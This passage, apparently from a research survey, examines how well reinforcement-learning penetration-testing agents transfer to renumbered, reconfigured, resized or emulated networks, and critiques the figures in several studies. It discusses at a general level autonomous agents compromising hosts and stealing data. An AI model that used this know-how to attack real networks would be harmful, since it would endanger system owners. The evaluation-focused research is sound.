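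The comparison may account for much of the gap. The control agents and transfer agents differ in how many networks they trained on, how long they trained, and which addresses they faced at the test. A fairer comparison would test one frozen agent, trained on all five networks, on both a familiar network and the new one. The study's analysis of behaviour seems to include such a run for the single-buffer DQN. Lukáš and colleagues report that this agent won less often than the random agent on the seen network, and that its win rate was about the same on the unseen one. If so, it had almost no generalisation gap, because it had no working policy to transfer.

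Freezing the policy also hurt performance when the network stayed the same. The single-buffer control won 47.6 per cent of its episodes during training and 25.2 per cent once frozen. During training the agent makes some random moves, which can get it out of a dead end. A frozen DQN always takes the highest-scoring action, so it can't escape this way. MAML takes the same twelve numbers as input but samples its action from a probability distribution, even during the test. This may partly explain why it did so much better, along with its practice on the test network and its much longer training.

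### Addresses can return through the order of a list

Even without addresses in its input, DQN could choose differently after renumbering if it breaks ties by list order and the new addresses change which of two identical-looking servers comes first. This is an inference that Lukáš and colleagues didn't test.

Several features of the simulator make this plausible. Stratosphere IPS documents that observations store hosts as sets of addresses. A set has no fixed order, so a program that loops over it may process the hosts in an order that depends on their addresses. Sorting the hosts by address might not help. Stratosphere IPS explains that the simulator's built-in renumbering option preserves the relations between networks but picks the addresses inside each network at random, so the sorted order can change too. Stratosphere IPS's notes for a release in April 2026, after the study, *NetSecGame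 v0.2.0*, describe a change to the renumbering that preserves the relative distances between hosts.

Other agents have relied on order in this way. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024) describes automated defenders that receive a fixed list of numbers about the hosts. Some of the defenders' commands always fail on the attacker's starting host. A defender can recognise this host only by its place in the list, which therefore works as a hidden identifier.

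Training on many arrangements can reduce the problem. Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, trained attacking agents on many rearrangements of three small networks and tested them on new ones. A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs several copies of the agent in parallel, solved the new arrangements. DQN failed at the first stage, which had only 24 arrangements of one scenario, even though the search for good settings covered more than 4,000 agents across all the methods. DQN can therefore struggle with rearranged hosts even during training.

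### Learning five networks one after another

A neural network can lose its ability to do an old task when it learns a new one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an extreme case in which an agent from the same family as DQN cycled through several Atari games and, each time it returned to a game, had retained nothing it had learned there.

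Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same with a simulated car. They trained agents on four parking tasks that differed only in the angle of the spaces. When PPO agents learned the tasks one after another, their success rate on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of about 90 percentage points by the end. When the task changed at random between episodes, the agents did about as well as agents trained on each task alone. An agent with a store of one million past steps kept its first skill for longer, but began to lose it as newer data replaced the old.

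Lukáš and colleagues trained the DDQN and concept-based agents on the five networks in sequence, and their description of DQN suggests they trained it the same way. But forgetting can't explain DQN's failure by itself. If the networks differed only in their addresses, and the twelve numbers left those out, all five would be the same task for DQN, and it would have trained on that task for 5,000 episodes with nothing to forget. Forgetting could matter only if something else the agent could detect, such as the order of the hosts, also changed.

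Forgetting is a more natural explanation for DDQN, because its embeddings did differ between networks. It could also resolve a contradiction in the study. Lukáš and colleagues report that DDQN won 100 per cent of episodes in all five training networks, but their analysis of behaviour gives its win rate on a seen network as zero. Both figures could be right if they measured the 100 per cent as the agent finished training on each network and the zero after it had trained on the others. This wouldn't work if the seen network was the last of the five, because DDQN had no later training that could have made it forget that network.

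### A role-based description with numbers in it

The concept-based agent did best among those that learned by playing the game, but it also fell well short of its training performance. Each training run was set to stop once a frozen copy of the policy won 95 per cent of its test episodes, and four of the five runs reached that threshold. On the sixth network the final policy won 65.5 per cent, averaged over 100 random seeds, about 30 points below the threshold. This is far better than the random agent's 6 per cent, and Lukáš and colleagues describe it as reliable generalisation, but an agent that ignored addresses shouldn't lose 30 points from renumbering.

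Stopping at a 95 per cent win rate explains a little of the difference, because a policy is more likely to pass on a lucky set of test episodes and its true win rate may be somewhat lower. The agent picks at random when several machines fit the same concept, but this should affect its results equally in old and new networks.

The concepts may be a larger problem. They include a running number as well as the machine's role, as in "host0" followed by its services. If the program numbers the machines in the order it lists them, the number is an identifier. Renumbering the addresses can then change which machine is host0, so that the agent looks up values it learned for a different one. This too is an inference, but shuffling the list without changing any addresses would be an easy check.

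The fifth training run also suggests that the networks differed in more than their addresses. It had not reached 95 per cent after 230,000 episodes, more than two-thirds of the agent's total training. The runs seem to correspond to the five training networks. If they do, one network was much harder for the agent than the others, which would be unexpected if only the addresses differed, because the agent was meant to ignore them.

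ReAct's results also vary between networks, although it didn't train on any of them. Lukáš and colleagues counted the actions that made progress while they were collecting ReAct's episodes to train LLM-BERT. The average win took about 9 such actions in the network where ReAct was most efficient and about 19 where it was least efficient. The addresses are part of the language model's input, so different ones may lead it to act differently. The order of the machines may matter too. Either way, variation this large makes it risky to assume that the sixth network was exactly as hard as the first five.

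### Agents that played under different conditions

Lukáš and colleagues caution that they compared complete agent designs, which had different amounts of computing power and different kinds of help. The win rates therefore don't show which part of a design made it succeed. ReAct relies on a very large pretrained model, and DDQN received a full list of possible actions at the start. MAML played with a goal that moved between episodes, which is harder than learning to reach a fixed one.

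The concept-based agent had more than 60 times as many training episodes as DQN. It also used hand-written rules to filter out repeated actions, connections the firewall was known to block, and searches of machines whose data it had already found. Some of its 65.5 per cent may come from these rules. The random agent chose from the unfiltered list of actions, so its 6 per cent doesn't show how much the rules helped. A random agent with the same rules would be a better baseline.

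DDQN trained on an altered reward. It gained 50 points when an action changed the state, lost 50 when one didn't, and gained 100 for stealing the data, with all rewards then divided by ten. Two discoveries were therefore worth as much as the theft. Such a bonus helps an agent learn when successes are rare, but it also rewards continued exploration, and DDQN failed on the new network because it kept exploring. The embeddings are still the better-supported explanation, but training without the bonus would show whether the bonus contributed.

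### Figures that disagree

The dual-buffer DQN has two reported win rates for the same test, 2.47 per cent in its own results and 3.07 per cent in the overall comparison. Its average return of −104.45 in that comparison fits the higher rate. With 97.82 steps per episode and a penalty of 10 for each loss, a win rate of 3.07 per cent gives −104.44, while 2.47 per cent gives about −105.1. Both rates are below the random agent's, so the conclusion is the same with either.

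A mismatch in the returns matters more. The overall comparison lists an average return of 62.0 for the concept-based agent, almost level with ReAct's 63.9. But the concept-based agent trained on its own reward scale, with 1,000 for a win and −100 for running out of time. At its win rate of 65.53 per cent, those two values produce its separately reported return of 620.8, with no deduction for steps. The comparison table seems to contain this number divided by ten. On the scale that fits MAML and DQN, the agent would earn about 65.5 for wins and lose 67.2 for steps and 3.4 for timeouts, for a return of −5.1. That is close to LLM-BERT's −6.5 and far below ReAct's. The published returns therefore make concept-based Q-learning look nearly as efficient as ReAct, although it used more than twice as many steps per episode.

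### One held-out set of addresses

All the transfer scores come from one new set of addresses in one scenario. Running 500 episodes there measures performance on that network fairly precisely, but not how much the result would change with another set. Lukáš and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on more held-out address assignments and in other scenarios. They also note that they left out agents designed to ignore the order of hosts. Including those agents would be particularly useful if order caused some of the losses.

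They nevertheless recommend language-model agents when an attacker knows nothing about the target network, concept-based agents when a similar network is available for training, and meta-learning when several related networks are. ReAct's result supports the first recommendation for renumbered versions of this scenario. The case for meta-learning is weaker, because MAML won less often than the concept-based agent even after practising on the test network.

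A better test would start with a frozen agent that performs well on a network from its training. One version of that network would keep the addresses and shuffle the order of the hosts, and another would change the addresses and keep the order. For automated defenders, Wolk and colleagues built two scenarios that shuffle the order of hosts in two subnets, and *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* reuses them. Stratosphere IPS explains that the April release of NetSecGame accepts a seed that reproduces the same renumbering each time. Researchers could therefore give every agent the same hundred sets of addresses and measure how much each agent's win rate varies between them.

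## Changing host configuration, size and layout, and moving to real machines

In the renumbering test of Lukáš and colleagues, the machines and their connections were supposed to stay the same. Other researchers have changed the setup of individual machines, the size and layout of the network, or the simulator, or have moved agents from a simulator to virtual machines running real software. Bigger changes haven't always caused bigger losses in performance. In one of the worst failures, agents that won every attempt in a simulator won almost none on virtual machines arranged in the same way, because the simulator handled the firewall incorrectly.

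### The same flaw on a differently configured machine

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could still attack a machine after its configuration changed but its flaw did not. They took 20 machines from an open-source collection of deliberately vulnerable software, each running a different product with a known flaw. For each machine they built three variants, 60 in total, with different ports, services, operating system versions and web fingerprints (the details that a scan of a website returns, such as the name and version of its software). Each agent trained on one original machine and then attacked that machine's three variants with its policy frozen. They repeated the test with three random seeds.

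They compared three kinds of agent: plain PPO; April, an earlier design by much the same team; and GAP, their new method, which adds a stage of training on simulated variants of the original machine.

| Agent | Success rate on altered machines | Reward lost between original and altered machines |
|---|---|---|
| April | 14% | 990 |
| PPO | 44% | 624 |
| GAP, 3 simulated variants | 83% | 172 |
| GAP, 5 simulated variants | 92% | 52 |
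| GAP, 8 simulated variants | 91% | 61 |

All the agents did well on the original machines. April's score fell by 990 points on the variants, nearly the 1,000 points awarded for compromising a machine. If April always succeeded on the originals, failing on 86 per cent of the variants would by itself account for 860 of the 990 points.

The likely cause resembles the problem that Lukáš and colleagues' DDQN agent had with addresses. GAP's agent also works from embeddings, and its embeddings encode the text that scanning tools return. A new port or operating system changes the embedding even when the right exploit is the same. An agent trained on only one machine can't learn which details matter. The port number and the name of the vulnerable product never vary in training, so they predict the flaw equally well.

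GAP's simulated variants remove this link, and five variants were enough. The results for five and eight variants differ by less than one machine in 60, which is too little to show which number is better. GAP combines varied machines with MAML, but no agent in the comparison trained on the varied machines with plain PPO, so the results also don't show how much each part contributed. Training and testing varied the same kinds of detail, so GAP's 92 per cent is evidence only about machines that differ in ways its designers expected.

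Zhou and colleagues also moved each agent to a randomly chosen machine with a different flaw and let it continue learning there, with 1,000 actions to choose from. At the start, GAP earned 589 points on average, April 367, PPO 130 and an untrained agent 47. April clearly beat PPO here, although it had done worst on altered machines with the same flaw. GAP's 589 points don't necessarily mean that many of its attacks succeeded, because agents also earned 100 points for gathering information such as the operating system and the running services, and those scans work on any machine.

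GAP took 2,429 seconds on average to train on the new machine, compared with 3,129 for April and 4,045 for an agent trained from scratch. These times exclude the earlier training on the first machine, so the approach saves time overall only if the agent is reused often enough to make up for that training.

### Swapped machines and added routes

Wolk and colleagues tested their six trained automated defenders, rather than attackers, on three altered versions of the original network. In the first, four office computers swapped operating systems and services, and the attacker discovered later machines by a different path. In the second, two servers swapped operating systems and services. The third kept the machines the same but added routes the attacker could take from the office computers to the servers.

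The swaps made the defenders' scores 30 to 213 per cent worse. The extra routes made them at most 43 per cent worse, and one defender's score improved by 2 per cent. Each defender read the network as a row of bits, with each position assigned to a particular host, so after a swap it applied what it had learned about one machine to another. It also set up decoy services that suited the old operating system but were useless on the new one.

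Scores are negative, so a drop of more than 100 per cent means that the penalties more than doubled. Because good defenders start with smaller penalties, percentages make their losses look larger. A defender that combined the votes of seven models fell from −58.6 to −183.6, a drop of 125 points, or 213 per cent. A weaker one, which chose an action and then a target, fell from −120.2 to −255.6, a drop of 135 points but only 113 per cent.

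Wolk and colleagues expect extra routes to be the more common problem in practice, because a defender usually knows its own machines but not every path between them. An attacker entering an unfamiliar network knows neither the machines nor the paths, so the larger losses from the swaps are more relevant to offensive agents.

### New sizes and layouts

A 2023 experiment by Janisch and colleagues was an early test of an attacking agent on networks of a new size and layout. Their agents trained on two layouts. Both had an entry subnet with the users' computers behind it, and one also had a subnet of sensitive machines. The agents then faced two new layouts, each with three subnets behind or around the entry point. In one, a database subnet lay behind the users' computers, and in the other, the attacker started among those computers. Each layout had a small version, with at most five hosts per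 subnet, and a medium version, with up to ten. The experiment tested agents trained on small networks on medium ones, and vice versa. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and each result is an average of six training runs.

The experiment compared two designs, both trained with PPO. The first was an ordinary neural network with 77,294 parameters and exactly 30 input slots for hosts, with unused slots filled with zeros. Each slot had its own parameters, so what the network learned about a host in the third slot didn't help when a similar host appeared in the seventh. The second design had 4,684 parameters. It applied the same small calculation to every host and combined the result with a summary of all the hosts, so it could handle any number of hosts.

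The two designs did about equally well on their training networks. On the novel layouts, the size-invariant design did better in both directions, from small networks to medium and from medium to small. Training on small networks would leave many of the fixed-input design's 30 places empty, so the parameters attached to them would hardly train. Training on medium networks reduced this disadvantage, but the fixed-input design still did worse.

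The published plots don't show how much performance either agent lost on the new networks. They show average reward per step, and Janisch and colleagues warn that the scales aren't comparable between training and novel networks, or between the two experiments. One of the training layouts contains no sensitive machines, so even a perfect attacker can't earn a positive reward there. Both test layouts include a subnet where sensitive machines are common. An agent could therefore earn more on the new networks while attacking them less well. The plots only support comparing the two agents on the same networks. Size and layout also changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them hurt the fixed-input agent.

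Dividing each score by the best possible score would make results from different networks comparable, but the random generator sometimes puts sensitive machines where no attacker can reach them. In *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024) therefore calculated what an attacker could reach from each starting host. They generated networks of 50 to 100 hosts in a modified CyberBattleSim and sorted them by connectivity, a measure of how few steps an attacker needs to get from one host to another. They discarded the least connected group and kept four groups of 100 networks. In each group, they used 60 networks for training, 20 for choosing the best version of the agent and 20 for the final test. They repeated the process 20 times, with a new split each time.

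The agent considers two hosts at a time, one it controls and one possible target. It can try an attack or switch to another host. Its input and list of actions therefore stay the same size however large the network is.

With 1,500 steps per episode, the agent found 79.9 per cent (±0.8 percentage points) of the "attack paths" in new networks. Terranova and colleagues use this term for single links between hosts, not complete routes from the starting host to a goal. A link from one host to another exists if a flaw on the first exposes a working password for the second. A chain of three hosts has two links, so an agent that finds only the first has found half of the attack paths without reaching the last host.

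The agent took over a lower share of the reachable hosts, 68.7 per cent. This figure is easier to interpret than the share of links found, because several links can lead to the same host, so finding another link doesn't always mean taking another machine. With 500 steps, the agent found 61.3 per cent of the links and took 58.8 per cent of the hosts. In the longest episodes, the shortest attack on the same hosts would have needed only 18 per cent as many actions as the agent used. An analyst looking for weak points in a model of a network can accept that, but the extra actions would give a monitoring system many more chances to notice a real intruder.

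Terranova and colleagues also trained agents on one connectivity group and tested them on another. Within 500 steps, agents trained on the most connected networks took 52.4 per cent of the reachable hosts in the least connected networks, compared with 56.6 per cent for agents trained on the least connected networks. When tested on the most connected networks, agents trained on the least connected group took 59.9 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for agents trained on the most connected group. No mismatch between groups lowered the share of hosts taken by more than seven percentage points.

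A change of layout was therefore a minor problem for this design. But every network came from the same generator and drew on the same four types of vulnerability, and Terranova and colleagues note that a new vulnerability would require retraining. Zhou and colleagues exposed their agent to new vulnerabilities, but only on one machine at a time. Neither study tested an unfamiliar layout and unfamiliar vulnerabilities together.

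### From one simulator to another

All the simulated networks so far followed the conventions of one simulator. Other simulators represent the same kind of attack with different observations and actions, so an agent that has learned one simulator's conventions may fail in another. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained agents with PPO in CyberWheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and ran the frozen policies in NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim.

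Software written for the study converts each simulator's observations into a common record of how far the attack on each host has progressed. The agent picks a host to take to the next stage, and the software turns that choice into an action in the simulator in use. One version of the agent also has an encoder, a neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators hard to tell apart. The NetSecGame test ran 500 episodes of up to 25 steps for each of three seeds.

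| Agent | Win rate in CyberWheel | Win rate in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.2% |
| Inputs and actions matched by position only | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-written translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

A win rate of 47 per cent in a simulator the agent never trained in is substantial when random play almost never wins. But the encoder's contribution is doubtful, because in NetSecGame the agent won slightly less often with the encoder than without it. Saika and colleagues emphasise that the encoder cut the gap between the simulators from 52 points to 15, and they conclude that it learned a representation that doesn't depend on the simulator. The gap shrank because the agent did much worse in CyberWheel with the encoder. The agent with no translation had an even smaller gap, at eight points, and won least often of the three.

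In CyberBattleSim, where the task was to take over eight hosts in a chain, the agent with an encoder won all 20 episodes, while the agent without one took no useful action and won none. A random agent also won none, but it seems to have picked from the simulator's own actions rather than acting through the translation software. That software does part of the attacker's work, and at one stage it tries all the available vulnerabilities in turn. A random agent acting through the same software would show how much of the success came from the policy.

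The encoder also needed a sample of observations from the target simulator before the test. The policy did not learn from rewards in that simulator, so the result still counts as zero-shot in the usual sense. But an intruder who has never seen the target network would not have such a sample.

### A simulator that got the firewall wrong

Researchers call the difference between a simulator and the system it represents the reality gap. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* divides it into how faithfully the simulator reproduces the network and its users, and how well the designer has turned the job into a learning task. An agent can exploit accidental features of a simulator, score highly there and behave unpredictably elsewhere.

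Janisch and colleagues list several such simplifications in their own simulator. An exploit works whenever the matching service is running, although a real service may be patched or configured unusually. The firewall allows either all traffic between two subnets or none, whereas a real one may block individual ports. The agent can't collect passwords on one machine and use them on another.

Such simplifications can greatly reduce an agent's performance, as Nguyen (2024) found with PenGym in *Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. PenGym builds NASim's example networks out of virtual machines and carries out the agent's actions with real tools. The largest network had 16 hosts in six subnets. Nguyen trained five agents with ordinary Q-learning and five with a version that also learns from stored past steps, and gave each agent ten attempts at the network.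 The layout was the same in training and testing, so any drop in performance had to come from the move to virtual machines.

| Where the agents trained | Learning method | Wins in the simulator | Wins on virtual machines | Average steps on virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASim | Q-learning | 10 of 10 | 0.2 of 10 | 1,983 |
| NASim | With stored steps | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2,000 (the limit) |
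| Corrected NASim | Q-learning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 25.9 |
| Corrected NASim | With stored steps | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 30.9 |
| Virtual machines | Q-learning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 24.5 |
| Virtual machines | With stored steps | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 22.9 |

The 0.2 is an average over five agents, so it corresponds to one win in 50 attempts. The average number of steps implies that this win took about 1,130 steps, while a program that tried every possible action needed 681. The trained agents were therefore worse than a blind search, although they had finished in about 25 steps in the simulator.

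Nguyen traced the failure to three errors in NASim. Its firewall let through attacks from the internet on services it was supposed to block, so agents could learn attacks that a real firewall would stop. Scans reported services that the firewall should have hidden. A host could also launch a remote attack on itself. After Nguyen corrected these errors, agents trained in the simulator won every attempt on the virtual machines too, taking at most a few more steps than agents trained on those machines.

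The same errors were harmless in a network of three hosts, where agents trained in the uncorrected simulator finished in seven steps on virtual machines, as did agents trained on those machines. In a network of eight hosts, these simulator-trained agents still reached the goal, but they took an average of 214 steps on virtual machines, compared with 21 in the simulator. A successful trial on a small emulated network is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is good enough for larger ones.

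An earlier conference paper, *PenGym* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), suggested that realistic training helps even at the smallest size. In its tests, also with three hosts, agents trained on virtual machines averaged 7.72 steps, compared with 11.95 for agents trained in simulation. The thesis's later tests found no such difference.

PenGym's virtual machines are more predictable than a working network. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the framework stores the result of an action the first time the action succeeds and reuses it for the rest of the training run or test attempt. This removes most chance failures and helps explain why, for the slower learning method, training on virtual machines took only about 1.2 times as long as in the corrected simulator. Each agent was trained and tested on the same network, so the results don't show how an agent would perform on an unfamiliar network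 of real machines.

### One emulated attack

In 2023, Janisch and colleagues ran one agent in an emulated network of ten virtual hosts, including a router and the attacker's own machine. They had trained the agent, which used the size-invariant design, in the simulator on the two small layouts. The agent took over the entry machine, discovered four more hosts through it, broke into one that held nothing of value, and moved on to a host in another subnet. It had recovered the sensitive file after 17 steps. The published log leaves out a few pointless scans.

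Some actions failed because a connection dropped, and some exploits failed for no obvious reason. The agent repeated these actions until they succeeded, though it had no strategy for doing so. A failed action leaves the observation unchanged, and the agent has no memory, so it usually selects the same action again. This works when the failure is temporary, but against a firewall that always blocks the attack, repetition would use up the episode.

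It's unclear whether the agent had trained on this network's layout. The main text describes the network as a new instance of a training layout, which matches the command at the top of the log, but the appendix names a layout the agent hadn't trained on, with an extra subnet. If the main text is right, the trial combined real software with a familiar layout.

One success proves that the attack was possible. The software must have translated the agent's choices into working actions, and turned the results into observations accurate enough for the agent to continue sensibly across several machines. But one success is very little evidence of how often the attack would work. An agent that succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on its first, so a single success can't rule out a rate that low. Janisch and colleagues call the experiment qualitative, but they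 also conclude that it verifies the simulator's realism. Nguyen's results a year later cast doubt on that conclusion, because a simulator from the same family passed with a small network and failed with a bigger one.

### Recording a real machine instead of modelling it

GAP avoids some of these problems by building its simulator from recordings, a procedure Zhou and colleagues call real-to-sim-to-real. The agent first learns to attack an actual virtual machine, and the program saves the scanning tools' output to build a simulated copy of the machine. A language model uses this copy and a public description of the machine's flaw to write plausible scan results for other machines with the same flaw, which human experts check. The agent trains on these invented machines, then returns to virtual machines with altered configurations.

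The first copy repeats what real tools returned, so it can't contain a mistaken rule about what a scan would show on that machine. The invented variants are less well supported, because an expert can judge whether a scan result looks plausible, but nobody has to build the machine and confirm that the attack works on it. The final test makes up for this by using altered machines that run real software, on which the agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

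With 60 test machines and three seeds, this is much stronger evidence of transfer to real software than a single emulated attack. But the task is narrower, because the agent attacks one machine and never has to find its way through a network. Zhou and colleagues chose flaws for which reliable exploits exist, which avoids the unexplained failures that Janisch and colleagues saw. They acknowledge that their machines are somewhat idealised and that they left out complications such as honeypots, decoy machines set up to catch intruders.

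### Emulation tests in 2026

Tests on emulated networks were still rare in 2026. Nyberg and colleagues modelled their simulated network on an emulated one but ran their agents only in the simulator. They described a proper evaluation in the emulated network as a major piece of work "without much precedent", and tried to prepare for the move by varying the size of the network, the attacker's policy and its entry point during training. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trained defensive agents in a simulator and then evaluated them in a target network that contained both attackers and ordinary users, using software to translate events and actions between the simulator and the target network.

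Saika and colleagues included an emulated version of NASim in their study of attackers, but they report no win rates for it. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical mixes, to compare the agents' mix of actions with that of a policy run directly on the emulator. The two translated policies scored 0.087 and 0.085, against 0.111 for an untranslated one. They call this strong behavioural similarity, but the untranslated policy, which never won, didn't score much worse. The measure counts only how often an agent uses each of five types of action, so an agent could score well while aiming at the wrong hosts throughout. Saika and colleagues describe direct emulation as an open challenge, and name mismatched exploit versions, delayed feedback and unpredictable services among the obstacles.

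## Choosing the networks an agent trains on

An agent that trains on only a few networks can do well by working out which one it is in and replaying a route that worked there before. In 2025 Simon and colleagues measured this with StochNASim, their simulator that generates a new network of five to eight hosts for each episode. They trained some agents on these changing networks and others on four fixed ones, one of each size. The agents trained on fixed networks earned an average return of 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. The agents trained on changing networks earned 167 on both familiar and new networks. A researcher who saw only the training scores would choose the agents that had memorised their networks. Those agents also seemed to learn faster, because they stopped improving after 250,000 steps, while the others needed the full million.

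Each of the four fixed networks had a different number of hosts, so an agent could identify the network by counting them. Scanning a given host also always produced the same result. Simon and colleagues conclude that the agents learned a lookup table from observation sequences to actions, which was useless once the sequences changed.

Some regularities remain even when a new network is generated every time. StochNASim puts at most five ordinary users' machines in a subnet, so in a network of seven hosts the seventh is always in the same place. Four of the five agent designs in the study did best on networks of seven hosts, and Simon and colleagues think the agents had learned to head for the seventh. The test networks came from the same generator, so this habit raised the test scores as well, but it might lower scores on networks from a different generator.

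### Why the best policy in training can fail elsewhere

A larger problem remains even if an agent never memorises a route. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, point out that a limited set of training networks is consistent with many different ideas of how other networks work. Call each of these possibilities M, and write P(M | D) for its probability given the training experience D. The expected return on unseen networks is then

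J(π) = Σ P(M | D) R(π, M)

where R(π, M) is the return of the policy π if M is true. The agent can't observe which M is true, so it faces a partially observable problem even when every network is fully visible. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know about the world. Ordinary training looks for the best policy on the training networks alone. That works when one policy is best under every possibility, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that otherwise the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best achievable.

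In NASimJax, for example, a scan carries a penalty of 1 and an exploit a penalty of 3. There are six exploits per host, one for each combination of two operating systems and three services. Suppose that exactly one of the six works on the next server and that exploits never fail by chance.

An agent that recognises the server from training can use the right exploit immediately, for a total penalty of 3. An agent that first scans for the operating system and services incurs a total penalty of 5 in every network. Scanning is therefore wasteful in each training network, and training removes it. On an unfamiliar server, scanning first still gives a penalty of 5, while trying the exploits one after another gives 10.5 on average, and an agent that always repeats the same exploit may never get in. The best policy for new networks therefore includes scanning, even though it would be a mistake in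 any network the agent already knew.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a guessing game. An agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture, guessing until it is right and losing a point for each wrong answer. A DQN agent learned the training pictures, but when it misjudged a new one it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Two modified agents did as well in training and better on new pictures. After a mistake, one guessed at random and the other worked down its list of likely answers. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, a PPO agent's score on unseen levels fell during training until it was below the untrained agent's.

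A policy for unfamiliar networks needs some way to change course after a failure, usually memory, or randomness if the policy has no memory. Ghosh and colleagues warn that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be. Training on more networks helps by reducing that uncertainty.

### How a generator builds a network

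Nobody could design enough training networks by hand, so researchers write a program to generate them. In NASimJax, Simon and colleagues build each network in four stages:

1. **Place the hosts.** The generator spreads a fixed number of hosts at random over a fixed number of subnets. One subnet is the internet, which contains only the attacker's machine, and another is a buffer zone between the internet and the internal subnets.
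2. **Assign software and targets.** Each host gets an operating system and a random selection of vulnerable services and processes. Some hosts have none, like well-maintained machines in a real company. Each host also has a 15 or 20 per cent chance of being a target, depending on the size of the network.
3. **Repair impossible cases.** The generator makes the repairs described earlier, adding vulnerable software where the attacker would otherwise get stuck.
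4. **Connect the subnets.** The generator draws links between subnets at random. A setting called the topology density, t_d, controls how likely each link is. The internet connects only to the buffer zone.

Links run in one direction, so the attacker may be able to go from one subnet to another but not back. The attacker has no route to some subnets, so their hosts play no part in the episode. The program always creates 16, 26 or 40 hosts, but the number the attacker can reach varies between networks.

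The third-stage repairs concern software, so they don't ensure that the attacker has a route to every target. But Simon and colleagues describe all the networks as solvable, which suggests that only reachable targets count. Their results support this, at least for networks of 26 hosts, where several agents won more than 90 per cent of episodes.

NASimJax doesn't model a defender, the risk of detection, data theft, the timing of exploits, or the steps an intruder takes to keep access to a machine. In an earlier version of the study, presented at a workshop in May 2026, Simon and colleagues also list firewall rules between subnets, varied starting points and networks that change over time as future work. An agent therefore can't practise hiding from a monitoring team or starting from an employee's computer, however many networks NASimJax generates.

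### Deciding which network to practise on next

The simplest way to use a generator is domain randomisation, which trains the agent on a new random network in every episode. GAP applied the same idea to single machines. Domain randomisation ignores what the agent can already do, so a beginner may get mostly networks it cannot solve, and an expert may get mostly easy ones.

Other methods choose the networks where the agent has most to learn, usually measured by regret. Regret is the difference between the return the best possible attacker would get in a network and the return the agent gets now. In the six-host company introduced earlier, the best attacker earns 92, so an agent that averages 30 has a regret of 62. Once the agent has mastered the network, its regret is zero. Regret is also zero in a network that nobody could compromise, because the best attacker fails too. *Beyond Fixed Tasks*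 (2025) gives this as an advantage of choosing networks by regret. Choosing the networks where the agent scores worst would fill its training with impossible ones.

Prioritized Level Replay, or PLR, stores promising networks and returns to them. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, developed it for video games. In NASimJax it works like this:

1. At the start of an episode, the program either generates a new network or picks one from its store. In most versions, each option has a 50 per cent chance.
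2. The agent plays the episode and learns from it.
3. The program gives the network a score that estimates how much the agent still has to gain there.
4. Networks with high scores stay in the store, which holds up to 10,000, and replace those with lower scores.

A stored score becomes unreliable as the agent improves, so the program also favours networks that it hasn't used for a while:

P(replay) = (1 − w) P(score) + w P(staleness)

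Suppose the store contains three networks, ranked first, second and third by score, and the agent last played them 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago. If the weight w is 0.3 and the score part is proportional to one over the rank, their chances of selection are 41, 28 and 31 per cent. The third network is more likely to be selected than the second because its score is the most out of date.

In ordinary PLR, the agent learns from both new and replayed networks. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a robust version that uses new networks only to calculate scores. The agent learns from fewer episodes, but the method gains a mathematical guarantee. If the agent and the selection process reach a point where neither can improve against the other, the agent's worst regret in any network is as small as possible. The guarantee assumes that the selection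 process uses the true regret, and training is not certain to reach such a point.

ACCEL adds an editing step. After the agent replays a stored network, the program makes a few small random changes to it, scores the result, and stores it if the score is high. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced the method, starting from empty rooms and gradually editing them into complicated mazes. In NASimJax, an edit can add or remove a vulnerable service or process, change an operating system, move a target, or add or remove a link between subnets.

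ACCEL relies on small edits changing the agent's regret only slightly. That is doubtful for computer networks, because removing one link can cut the attacker off from most of the hosts. Simon and colleagues had to check every edited network and sometimes choose a new target, because an edit could disconnect the only subnet that contained a target.

### Scores that may not measure regret

Nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated network, so these methods have to estimate regret. One common estimate, which NASimJax uses for PLR on its larger networks, is the highest return the agent has achieved in a network minus the return it now expects there.

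Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested how well such estimates work. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. The estimate just described was slightly higher on levels the agent solved more often, but it did not correlate with what they call learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Learnability is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and highest for those it solves half the time. Much of the training therefore went to levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agents predicted their own returns badly because they saw only a small part of their surroundings. Agents in penetration testing also have a limited view of the network.

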